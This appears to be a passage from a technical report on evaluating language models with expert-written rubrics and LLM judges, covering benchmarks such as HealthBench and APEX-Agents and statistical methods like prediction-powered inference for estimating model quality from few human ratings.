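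The expert then tries the rubric on outputs whose score should be obvious. An ideal answer should get full marks and an empty answer should get none. In Gumus's first test, the judge penalized empty answers as refusals on 14 of 30 questions. Gumus then reworded the criterion to cover only explicit refusals.

A second expert can review the criteria by reading them, but having an expert who is new to the task do it is a stricter test. For *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark of professional work, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had experts do 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch. This exposed a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or supporting data in 10% of those 96.

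Finally, people grade a sample of outputs on each criterion to validate the judge, and the evaluator reports the judge's wrong passes separately from its wrong fails.

### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is the best-known benchmark built this way. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes its 5,000 health conversations, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all, covering qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to TechRound, and the conversations span 49 languages. GPT-4.1 grades responses against each criterion.

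To check the grader, OpenAI had 186 of the physicians judge whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgements, usually two per case. The grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

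That is a low bar, because two physicians disagreed about 22% of the time. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so their agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.38. The check also covered only 34 general criteria, such as when to refer someone to emergency care, not the tens of thousands written for single conversations. Those specific criteria may well be easier to mark because they contain more of the facts, but a grader can behave differently on the two kinds. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B and found the new grader more lenient on the specific criteria and stricter on the general ones. HealthBench scores from different graders therefore aren't comparable, and no single correction would make them so.

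OpenAI also released two smaller versions. One uses only the 34 general criteria, which several physicians had validated, and the other contains 1,000 especially difficult conversations.

HealthBench Professional followed in 2026, with 1,135 criteria and 525 conversations based on clinicians' work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models. The benchmark adjusts scores for answer length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while answers by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The physicians' low score may mean that they missed things, but it may also mean that the criteria require more than a competent colleague would think to write. OpenAI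 built both the benchmark and the highest-scoring product, so an independent set of criteria would make the comparison more convincing.

Many of the same researchers also produced MentalHealthBench, which has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 criteria, 39% of them penalties. In China, *ClinConsensus* (2026) applies a similar approach to 2,500 cases, with 30 criteria each, and gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them.

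### APEX-Agents

Mercor's APEX-Agents uses rubrics for investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its 256 contributors had an average of 12.9 years' experience. Teams of contributors spent 5 to 10 days acting out a client project, which produced the emails, spreadsheets and documents an agent has to work with. They then wrote tasks that depend on those files, such as calculating a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a valuation model.

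A rubric has between 1 and 10 criteria, with an average of 4.06, and an agent passes a task only if it meets all of them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the first eight agents, passed 24.0% of tasks but averaged 39.5% when Vidgen and colleagues gave partial credit. The stricter measure suits work that a single error or omission makes useless, such as a valuation. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 75.5%, but on a revised version of the tasks.

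Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge. It agreed with the experts on 98.5% of 747 criterion marks that they had made independently, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.96. It wrongly passed 1.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly failed 1.9% of met ones. Wrongly failing met criteria matters more as agents improve. If the judge's mistakes were independent, a fully correct output with four criteria would fail about 7% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because the judge made no mistakes when it marked the experts' own model answers.

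Vidgen and colleagues found only one wrong pass among 84 criteria on which the judge graded its own output. This is reassuring, but 84 criteria are too few to rule out a bias, and even a small bias could matter because Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.2 by only one percentage point.

### Does a rubric make the judge trustworthy?

APEX-Agents is a favourable case, because many of its criteria require a particular figure. In June 2026, Peng, Qi and colleagues published a broader test in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They collected 2,458 pairs of a criterion and an output, which was either a research report or a record of a coding agent at work. Two groups of people labelled every pair independently, agreeing with a kappa of 0.81, and then settled their disagreements. This took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per criterion.

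Peng and colleagues measured the balanced accuracy of 18 judges, for which random guessing gives 50%. The best scores were 94.7% on research reports, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 89.4% on coding work, by GPT-5.4. Human labels scored 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding before disagreements were settled. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as trained people, at least on well-written criteria, since Peng and colleagues had removed any that were subjective, bundled or impossible to check. Cheaper judges did much worse on the coding records, which were about seven times as long as the reports. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, scored 89.3% on reports but 70.8% on coding.

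Some judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding but too permissive on research, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction to a judge on every task.

The three leading judges often made different mistakes. On average, their errors overlapped by 16% on research and 21% on coding. Independent errors would overlap by roughly 4% and 7%, so the judges still tended to make some of the same mistakes. But a panel of different models may help more with well-written criteria than it did with Kohli's ambiguous sentence pairs. Having one judge vote several times also helped, though most of the gain came within three to five votes.

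Marking several criteria in one request saves money, but it can reduce accuracy. On coding records, every judge tested did worse with four or five criteria at once, often by more than 10 points. The effect on research reports was small and mixed.

AI judges did less well on Brazilian university entrance exams. In *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 marked written answers from 21 models for less than half a US cent per answer. On a sample of 200 criterion marks, two people agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.82, while Sabiá-4's kappas with the two people were 0.69 and 0.64. Its most common error was to mark a criterion as met when the people said it wasn't.

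Santos and colleagues argue that leniency is the better kind of error when the aim is to rank models. This is doubtful, because a judge that overlooks mistakes can hide the differences between good models, and the top five here were within 0.27 points on a 10-point scale. The sample is also small, with 200 marks from answers to only 11 questions, so a few awkward questions could have moved the kappas considerably.

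A rubric does not remove self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models mark criteria that a program could also check, such as whether an answer contained commas or whether code would pass a particular test. They counted how often each judge passed a criterion that the output had failed. Most judges made this mistake more often with their own code than with code by unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make it with its own code, though it was also the most accurate judge of code, at 97%. It probably passed very little failing code by other models, so even a modest bias would produce a very large ratio.

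Some of this may come from misunderstanding a problem the same way twice rather than from favouritism, but the errors go unnoticed either way.

Pombal and colleagues also tested the judges on HealthBench, where no program can determine the correct marks, so they used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. Six judges graded their own answers significantly more leniently, but four graded them significantly more harshly. GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points out of 100, and the largest distortion was about 10 points. Penalties, and criteria about communication, were more prone to bias than criteria about accuracy. On the instruction-following test, rubrics produced much less self-preference than pairwise comparisons, and using a panel of judges reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

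### What a rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge can't penalise an error that no criterion covers. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens by inserting one medical error into each answer in a set, for example by changing a dose. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A judge then marked both versions of each answer against the benchmark's rubric.

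Most often, the original answer and the version with an inserted error got the same rubric score. Counting each tie as half, the HealthBench rubrics favored the original 60% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the versions apart. HealthBench Professional was close to 50%, perhaps because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench. Rubrics were better at catching errors their writers could foresee, such as telling someone with urgent symptoms to wait. They were poor at catching wrong doses, even though the clinicians agreed that these were serious. Inserted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally, but the ties show that a high rubric score doesn't establish that an answer is safe.

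More criteria help only if they cover the right facts. Farrow and colleagues also searched for evidence on each claim in answers that tied under the rubric. The search flagged about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, but with so many flags, the search is more useful for choosing what a clinician should check than for marking answers automatically.

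A good answer can also score badly on a rubric whose author didn't anticipate it. In Dixit and Hosseini's study, a majority of five LLM judges called 56% of HealthBench Professional's criteria too rigid or badly aligned with the task. The judges barely agreed on which criteria had this fault, so the percentage is very uncertain. Gumus dealt with one form of this problem by listing several acceptable conclusions for 15 of the 65 questions, where a review's figures and its wording suggest different conclusions. For less predictable cases, an expert can read some of the lowest-scoring outputs without the rubric. If one of them is good, the evaluator should widen the criterion and regrade every model's outputs so that all scores are based on the same version.

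Expert disagreement is harder to fix, because a rubric turns one expert's opinion into the standard for every output. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between lenient and strict physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so replacing the most lenient or strict ones would achieve little. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but real medical uncertainty had no such effect. Adding the missing details to the task is therefore a sensible first step, although it would remove only a small part of the disagreement. If experts still differ on a criterion, the evaluator can leave it out of the main score and report it separately.

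### Rubrics written by models

Writing thousands of criteria by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have a language model draft them. The quality of the criteria depends on the material the model is given. For *BLUEX v2*, Sabiá-4 split the universities' official answers into separate criteria, which is much easier than deciding what a good answer should contain. However, Sabiá-4 also graded the models' responses and was one of the 21 models ranked. The official answers limit how much this could distort the ranking, but using a different judge would have removed an obvious source of doubt.

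A model writing a rubric without a reference answer tends to include too many criteria. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found that most examples in a collection of model-written rubrics had at least seven criteria. Deleting a few at random and retraining a judge on the rest changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. Their alternative gives a model two answers, one already known to be better. The model identifies the passages that explain the difference and writes criteria from them, and the researchers keep the rubric only if a judge using it picks the better answer. This produces shorter, more useful rubrics, but someone still has to supply the original preferences.

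Expert-written criteria seem to be considerably better than those a model drafts alone. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that on RubricBench, a test of rubrics, replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. The two sets of criteria were separate, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain an expert could get by correcting a model's draft.

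Gumus has set up a physician review that could help answer this. A script drafted the criteria from facts Gumus had extracted from each Cochrane review, and physicians are marking each criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure". If several physicians take part, they will work independently and settle their differences before the rubric becomes final. Gumus plans to publish the number of changes and the new scores, which will show whether the physicians' changes alter any conclusions about the agents.

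Reviewers given a finished list of criteria can easily reject a wrong one, but they may not notice that an important one is missing. An expert who writes down the most serious possible errors before reading the model's draft is more likely to catch the omission.

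## Estimating a model's quality from few human ratings

A rubric helps an LLM judge reach the right verdict on each output, but an evaluator often needs only an average or a ranking. A claim that a model passes 72% of requests, or that it beats last year's version, can be sound even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out or the evaluator measures and subtracts them. A few hundred human ratings can be enough to support such a claim if the evaluator uses them well.

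### More outputs or more raters

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,200 ratings. They could cover 1,200 outputs once each, or 400 outputs three times each. If $n$ outputs each get $K$ ratings, the variance of the average rating is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{nK}$$

The item variance measures how much the outputs differ in quality, where an output's quality is the average verdict a very large group of raters would give it. The rater variance measures how much individual ratings of the same output vary around that average. For pass-or-fail ratings of a model that passes half the time, plausible values are 0.15 for the item variance and 0.10 for the rater variance. Rating 1,200 outputs once each then gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, while rating 400 outputs three times each gives 2.1 points. Reaching 1.4 points with three raters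 per output would take 880 outputs and 2,640 ratings.

Rating a new output reduces both parts of the variance, while rating the same output again reduces only the part due to raters. When new outputs are free, one rating per output is therefore the best way to estimate an average. The formula holds only if rating errors are independent, which they are not if a handful of people do all the rating. If raters' personal leniency varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, a team of five adds an error of about 2.2 points, however many outputs they rate. Spreading the ratings over more people reduces this error. When two models are being compared, having each rater judge both on the same prompts also reduces it, because much of the leniency cancels out.

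More raters per output are still right in several situations. One is when outputs are expensive, as with GDPval, whose tasks took experienced professionals a long time to write. If a new output costs $c_o$ and a rating costs $c_r$, the most efficient number of raters is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_o}{c_r} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}}$$

With the variances above, using two raters per output is worthwhile when an output costs as much as six ratings. Using several raters also makes sense when the claim concerns only a fixed set of outputs. The item variance then disappears, and three ratings on each of 400 outputs give a standard error of 0.9 points. Several raters are also necessary when each verdict has to be right, as with the reference labels used to test an LLM judge. Even in a single-rating design, it is worth having a second person rate 100 or so outputs, because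 otherwise the evaluator can't estimate the rater variance.

Rater errors can also shift the average. If 90% of a model's outputs are good and each rater misjudges 20% of the good outputs and 20% of the bad ones, the measured pass rate with one rating per output will be about 74%, however many outputs the evaluator collects. Taking the majority vote of three independent raters would raise it to about 82%, still below the true 90%.

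Label errors affect rankings of models less than estimates of each model's quality. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, cite an earlier proof that, on questions with two possible answers, enough randomly mistaken labels will still rank models correctly, provided fewer than half are wrong and the errors don't depend on which model is being graded. They also tested this on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with labels that were only 60% accurate, and the ranking of ten leading models barely changed.

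### Choosing which outputs to rate

In a simple random sample, many ratings go to outputs whose verdicts are easy to predict. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and 20% are hard, and a model passes 95% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. Its true pass rate is 86%, and 200 random ratings measure it with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the evaluator can tell the two kinds of request apart beforehand, rating 100 of each and weighting the two pass rates by 80% and 20% cuts the standard error to 2.0 points, which would take about 300 random ratings to match.

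The best split gives each group a number of ratings proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its ratings. Here that means 127 easy requests and 73 hard ones, which is only slightly better than 100 of each.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, form such groups by ranking the outputs by an LLM judge's confidence and dividing them into groups of equal size. They then send more of the human ratings to groups where the labels are less certain. This method doesn't require knowing in advance which requests are hard, but it works only as well as the judge's confidence tracks real uncertainty.

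Without weights, the average of the 200 ratings in the example above would be 72.5%, almost 14 points too low, because half of the sample is hard. Each rating needs a weight of one divided by the probability that its output was selected. That probability can't be zero for any output. If people rate only the outputs on which a judge is unsure, for example, they will never find its confident mistakes. Very small probabilities are also a problem because they give a few ratings too much influence. If some outputs have a 1% chance of selection and others 50%, one rating from the first group counts as much as 50 from the second, and one unusual rating can change the estimate substantially.

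Weights can't fix a test set built from one model's failures. If the evaluator keeps only the prompts that an older model got wrong, that model will look worse than it is, and a new model with different weaknesses will look better by comparison.

### Choosing which models to compare

Ranking many models takes a great many comparisons, and even a site as busy as Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, can have too few. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the data behind Arena's mathematics ranking in October 2026 left open the possibility that the top model's true place was anywhere from 1st to 29th.

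An evaluator can learn more from a limited number of votes by choosing the next pair of models based on the votes so far. Comparing the best model with the worst adds very little information, so a site can concentrate on pairs that are close in quality, or on models that might be the best. Sargent and colleagues simulated 10,000 votes on ten models to see how often an evaluator could correctly identify the best one with statistical confidence. The evaluator succeeded in 38% of trials when pairs were chosen evenly, and in 52% when most of the votes went to pairs that included a model that might be the best.

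Uneven sampling can distort the ranking, because the Bradley–Terry formula puts all models on one scale and real preferences may not fit a single scale. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and A and C tie. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, A comes first. But if the site almost never shows A against B, A ranks level with C and B ranks above C, so B comes first, and collecting more votes in the same proportions won't change that.

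The remedy is again to divide each vote by the probability of choosing that pair. In the simulations, Sargent and colleagues used a policy that usually picked two of the five leading models, and calculated intervals meant to contain the true difference between two models 90% of the time. For the worst-affected pair, the intervals contained it 40% of the time without the weights and 88% with them. Anyone who reanalyses Arena's votes therefore needs the selection probabilities too. The method also works only if every pair keeps some minimum chance of selection, the selection policy eventually stabilizes, and users' prompts and tastes don't drift.

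### Correcting an LLM judge with a small human sample

An LLM judge can score every output, but Dorner and colleagues prove that if it agrees with people 85% of the time, its raw average can be up to 15 points too high or too low. The error can differ between models, so this level of agreement guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart. The order can even reverse completely. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and several models are right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. Each extra correct answer disagrees with the judge, so better models get lower scores.

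Prediction-powered inference uses people to measure the judge's error and then subtracts it. The evaluator draws a random sample of $n$ outputs for people to rate, leaves $N$ unrated, and has the judge score all of them. The estimate is the judge's mean over all outputs plus the average difference between the human and judge scores on the rated sample:

$$\hat\theta = \bar F_{\text{all}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - F_i)$$

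Here $Y_i$ is the human rating of output $i$ and $F_i$ is the judge's score. Suppose people rate 200 of 10,200 outputs. The judge passes 80% of all outputs and 78% of the rated ones, while people pass 70% of the rated ones. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%.

Because the sample is random, the average difference on the rated outputs is, in expectation, the average difference on all of them. The judge's bias therefore cancels whatever its size or cause. A poor judge adds noise, though, and can leave the evaluator worse off than using the human ratings alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

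$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar F_{\text{all}} - \bar F_{\text{rated}})$$

The difference in brackets shows whether the rated sample contains unusually good or bad outputs, by the judge's scores. In the example, the judge's pass rate is 2 points higher on the whole collection than on the sample, which suggests that the sample's outputs are slightly worse than the collection's. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate rises from 70% to 72%, as before. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it rises to 71%, and with $\lambda = 0$ it stays at 70% because the judge has no influence.

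To find the best weight, let $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$ be the variances of the human ratings and the judge's scores, and $c$ their covariance. The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n} - \frac{N}{n(N+n)}\left(2\lambda c - \lambda^2\sigma_F^2\right)$$

The reduction is largest at $\lambda = c/\sigma_F^2$, the slope of a regression of human ratings on judge scores. Putting this back in, and writing $r$ for the correlation between the two, gives

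$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

The first factor is the variance from the human ratings alone, so the second shows how much the judge helps. The table gives the number of human ratings that would, on their own, be as precise as 200 human ratings combined with judge scores.

| Correlation $r$ | Variance remaining | Worth with 10,000 unrated outputs | Worth with unlimited unrated outputs |
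|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 219 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 265 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 52% | 385 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 21% | 971 | 1,053 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a mediocre judge helps very little. The judge also can't predict the random part of a single person's rating. With the item and rater variances from the start of this section, even a judge that predicted the average opinion on every output perfectly would reach an $r^2$ of only 0.6, which would make each human rating as informative as 2.5 ratings without the judge.

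Extra judge scores soon add little. Ten outputs scored only by the judge for each human-rated one already provide 91% of the possible reduction in variance. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found this pattern in an Amazon test that measured the share of relevant products among the top four search results. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet cost $946 and cut the error to 3.50, about the same effect as 18 more human labels. Adding only 3,000 judged queries did almost as well, and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query.

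Divekar also compared three versions of a live search system, using 8,400 judge labels and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. The corrected scores produced a ranking that a live trial with customers then confirmed, whereas the judge's raw scores could not separate the versions.

The method requires the rated and unrated outputs to come from the same distribution. Ratings from last spring won't correct a judge's scores on this autumn's prompts if users now ask for different things. The evaluator must also choose the judge's prompt beforehand, because tuning it on the same ratings would make the measured error too small. The best weight has to be estimated from the same small sample too, so with very few ratings PPI++ may not improve the estimate and may even make it slightly worse.

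Agreement is a poor guide to the correlation, since it can be high even for a judge that passes everything. Kappa is more useful because, for yes-or-no verdicts, it equals the correlation when the judge and the raters pass the same share of outputs. In that case, a judge with a kappa of 0.5 is as useful as collecting a third more human ratings. The automated grader for GDPval, with a kappa of at most about 0.31, would have been as useful as about 11% more. The evaluator should calculate either kappa or the correlation from a single model's outputs, since data pooled from strong and weak models can show a high correlation merely because the judge can tell those models apart.

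### Why a judge no better than the model at most halves the work

New models are the hardest to evaluate and often the ones that matter most, and the available judges may be no more capable than the models themselves. Dorner and colleagues prove that this sharply limits what any correction can achieve. Their theorem concerns yes-or-no scores. Let $b$ be the share of the model's outputs that are truly good, and $AG$ the share on which the judge agrees with the true verdict. If

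$$0.5 \le AG \le b$$

then $r^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of each human label. Put the other way round, an evaluator still needs at least half as many labels as without the judge, even with unlimited judge scores.

A judge that passed everything would have an agreement rate of $b$, so the condition means that the real judge agrees with the truth no more often than such a judge would. Swapping "good" and "bad" shows that the same limit applies when the real judge agrees with the truth no more often than one that fails everything.

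The proof has two parts. In the first, Dorner and colleagues use a standard result, the Cramér–Rao bound, to show that no unbiased method that sees only these scores has lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. The evaluator learns only the overall share that the judge passes from the unrated outputs. To turn that share into the model's true score, the evaluator must also know how often the judge passes good outputs and how often it fails bad ones, and only the human-rated outputs provide this.

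The second part limits the correlation. Dorner and colleagues first do this by checking every possible pattern of judge errors, but they also give a shorter argument that covers judges with graded scores. Replace each judge score by $g$, the actual probability that an output with that score is good. This recalibration can't lower $r^2$. The share of the variance in the true verdicts that the judge leaves unexplained is then

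$$1 - r^2 = \frac{E[g(1-g)]}{b(1-b)}$$

Now count how often the judge would agree with the truth if it called each output good with probability $g$. This "soft agreement" equals $1 - 2E[g(1-g)]$. If it is no higher than $b$, then $E[g(1-g)]$ is at least $(1-b)/2$, and so

$$1 - r^2 \ge \frac{1}{2b} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

The judge therefore multiplies the value of each label by at most $2b$, which approaches 2 only for a nearly perfect model.

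Judges with the same agreement rate can differ in how much they help. Suppose 800 of a model's 1,000 outputs are good and a judge gets 200 verdicts wrong, so its agreement is 80%. It helps most if it catches all 200 bad outputs and wrongly rejects 200 good ones. Every output it passes is then good, as are half of those it rejects, and each human label is worth 1.6 labels without the judge. If it instead rejects 100 good outputs and passes 100 bad ones, each label is worth only 1.16. If it makes all 200 errors by passing bad outputs, it passes everything and adds no information.

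A weaker judge can help even less. On questions with two possible answers, if the new model is correct whenever the judge is, each human label is worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gain on three benchmarks with models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model, so it applies equally to newer judges.

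The limit does not apply when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model has failures, then by the theorem it can reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most a factor of four. A detailed rubric can make a judge that accurate. The APEX-Agents judge agreed with experts on single criteria with a kappa of about 0.96, while the agents failed most of the tasks. If that agreement held within one agent's outputs, the judge would reduce the number of human ratings needed by a factor of about 13.

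The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons between evenly matched models. A model that wins half the time has a $b$ of 0.5, so any judge better than chance violates the theorem's condition. For an impartial judge, the correlation is then $2AG - 1$, and the gain exceeds two when agreement is above about 85%. GPT-4 reached roughly that level on MT-Bench in 2023, with ties excluded, so a better judge could more than double the value of human votes. But few judges have shown much higher agreement on open-ended questions, partly because people disagree with each other.

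Dividing the outputs into groups may help, because a judge that is weaker overall could be stronger in some subjects. This was rare in practice. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, the gain stayed below two in every subject. Even when Claude, the stronger model, judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in only six subjects.

The theorem assumes that the method ignores the text of the prompts and outputs, and that its estimate is right on average. It therefore doesn't cover methods that use the text or accept some bias. Work from 2026 explores both kinds.

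### Using judge scores selectively

If a judge is reliable on some kinds of output and misleading on others, its overall correlation with human ratings may be near zero, which can lead PPI++ to discard its scores altogether. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, propose keeping the judge's scores only where they seem to help. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the same filter applies to the rated and unrated outputs, because it then removes the same kinds of scores from both.

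They tested the idea on a public collection of about 55,000 Arena comparisons. After they removed the ties, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human voter on 68% of the remaining 39,716. They then tried to estimate how often GPT-4-1106-preview, the most frequently compared model, had won. Human voters had preferred it in 76% of its 5,360 comparisons. GPT-5.2 agreed with them 72% of the time, less often than a judge that always voted for GPT-4-1106-preview would have. The correlation between GPT-5.2's votes and the human votes was only 0.18, so adding GPT-5.2's votes would improve the estimate about as much as collecting 3% more human votes.

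PPI++ therefore gave estimates that were barely better than those from the human votes alone. Xu and Sun then trained a simple classifier to predict from the text when GPT-5.2 and the voter would agree, and used GPT-5.2's verdicts only where the classifier predicted agreement. This gave clearly smaller errors in all their tests, which used 100 to 500 human votes and repeated each setting 1,000 times.

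The result is promising, but it depends on how well the filter can learn where the judge is right. Arena has tens of thousands of old votes for training the filter, while someone with 200 ratings of legal advice has to train it on those same ratings or find a similar set. Xu and Sun's proof for continuous data also assumes that the filter's mistakes shrink quickly as ratings accumulate, unless the evaluator trains it on separate data. Their ideal filter depends on whether people would rate an output above or below average, and an evaluator who can predict that well could use the prediction as a second judge.

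PP-Rank, a method from Sargent and colleagues, combines judge scores with the adaptive choice of models. It weights each human vote according to the probability of choosing that pair, then uses the judge's predictions on other prompts as PPI++ does. In the simulation where targeted sampling had established the best model in 52% of trials, adding the judge raised this to 74%. Across four ways of choosing pairs, PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error of the models' scores by 30–36%, about as much as collecting 1.4 to 1.6 times as many votes would. When sampling was very uneven, ordinary PPI++, which lacks the weights, gave intervals for some pairs that almost never contained the true difference.

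A reward model, which is a language model trained to predict human preferences, cast these votes in place of people. Sargent and colleagues had also tuned the judge's predictions to match the reward model's choices on a separate set of prompts. Real voters are noisier, so the gain on Arena would probably be smaller. The method also can't replace people altogether. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of showing people a particular pair falls towards zero, the estimate of that pair's win rate can no longer improve at the normal rate, unless the judge predicts every vote perfectly.

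### Correcting for a judge's error rates

Most of the limits on prediction-powered inference come from having to learn the judge's error rates from a few human labels. According to a formula in Shen and colleagues' paper, with 200 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a correlation of 0.5 between the two, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from 265 human labels alone. If the evaluator already knew exactly how often the judge passes good outputs and fails bad ones, the same data would give an estimate as precise as one from 2,700.

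That makes it tempting to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $p$ is the share of outputs that the judge passes, $q_1$ is the share of good outputs that it passes, and $q_0$ is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If a judge passes 80% of outputs and has a $q_1$ of 0.95 and a $q_0$ of 0.70, the implied true pass rate is 0.50 / 0.65, or 77%. The denominator is Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. As $J$ approaches 0, dividing by it magnifies small errors.

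Reusing the rates assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every model's outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key gives the true difference in accuracy. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen column uses one set of error rates for both models, while the PPI++ column uses a separate human-labelled sample for each.

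| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw judge | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, the estimated difference between the two models already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made the error much larger, with a confidence interval far from zero. One warning sign was that Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. In maths, the values of $J$ were higher and the judges' accuracy did not clearly differ between the two models, yet the shared correction still showed one model as better when they were practically tied.

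In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size. Since PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is poor, the most likely cause is a labelled sample that happened to favour Gemma. Using a separate sample for each model is clearly safer, but a sample can still be unrepresentative by chance.

The judge's error rates can also help test whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to keep the chance of approving an unsafe model below a chosen level, such as 5%. The test converts the limit on true failures into a limit on the share of outputs that the judge flags, then tightens it to allow for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates.

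Suppose the limit on a model's failure rate is 10%, and people have labelled 20 outputs bad and 180 good. The judge flags 90% of the bad outputs and 10% of the good ones, so it would flag 18% of outputs from a model that fails 10% of the time. After allowing for uncertainty, the test approves a model only if the judge flags fewer than 14.5% of 10,000 further outputs, the share expected at a true failure rate of 5.6%. The table compares this test with others on the same data, all with a 5% risk of wrongly approving a model at the limit.

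| Method | Estimated failure rate needed for approval |
|---|---|
| Error-rate test | below 5.6% |
| 200 human labels alone | below 6.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference | below 7.3% |
| Error-rate test with exactly known rates | below 9.2% |

In this example, the judge makes the error-rate test stricter than using no judge. The test uses the human labels only to measure the judge, not to estimate the model's quality directly. Almost 90% of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most outputs are good and a small error in estimating that rate affects every good output. Feng and colleagues accept that their test is less powerful than prediction-powered inference, but evaluators can use it to find out how good a judge has to be before it is worth using. The test assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both datasets.

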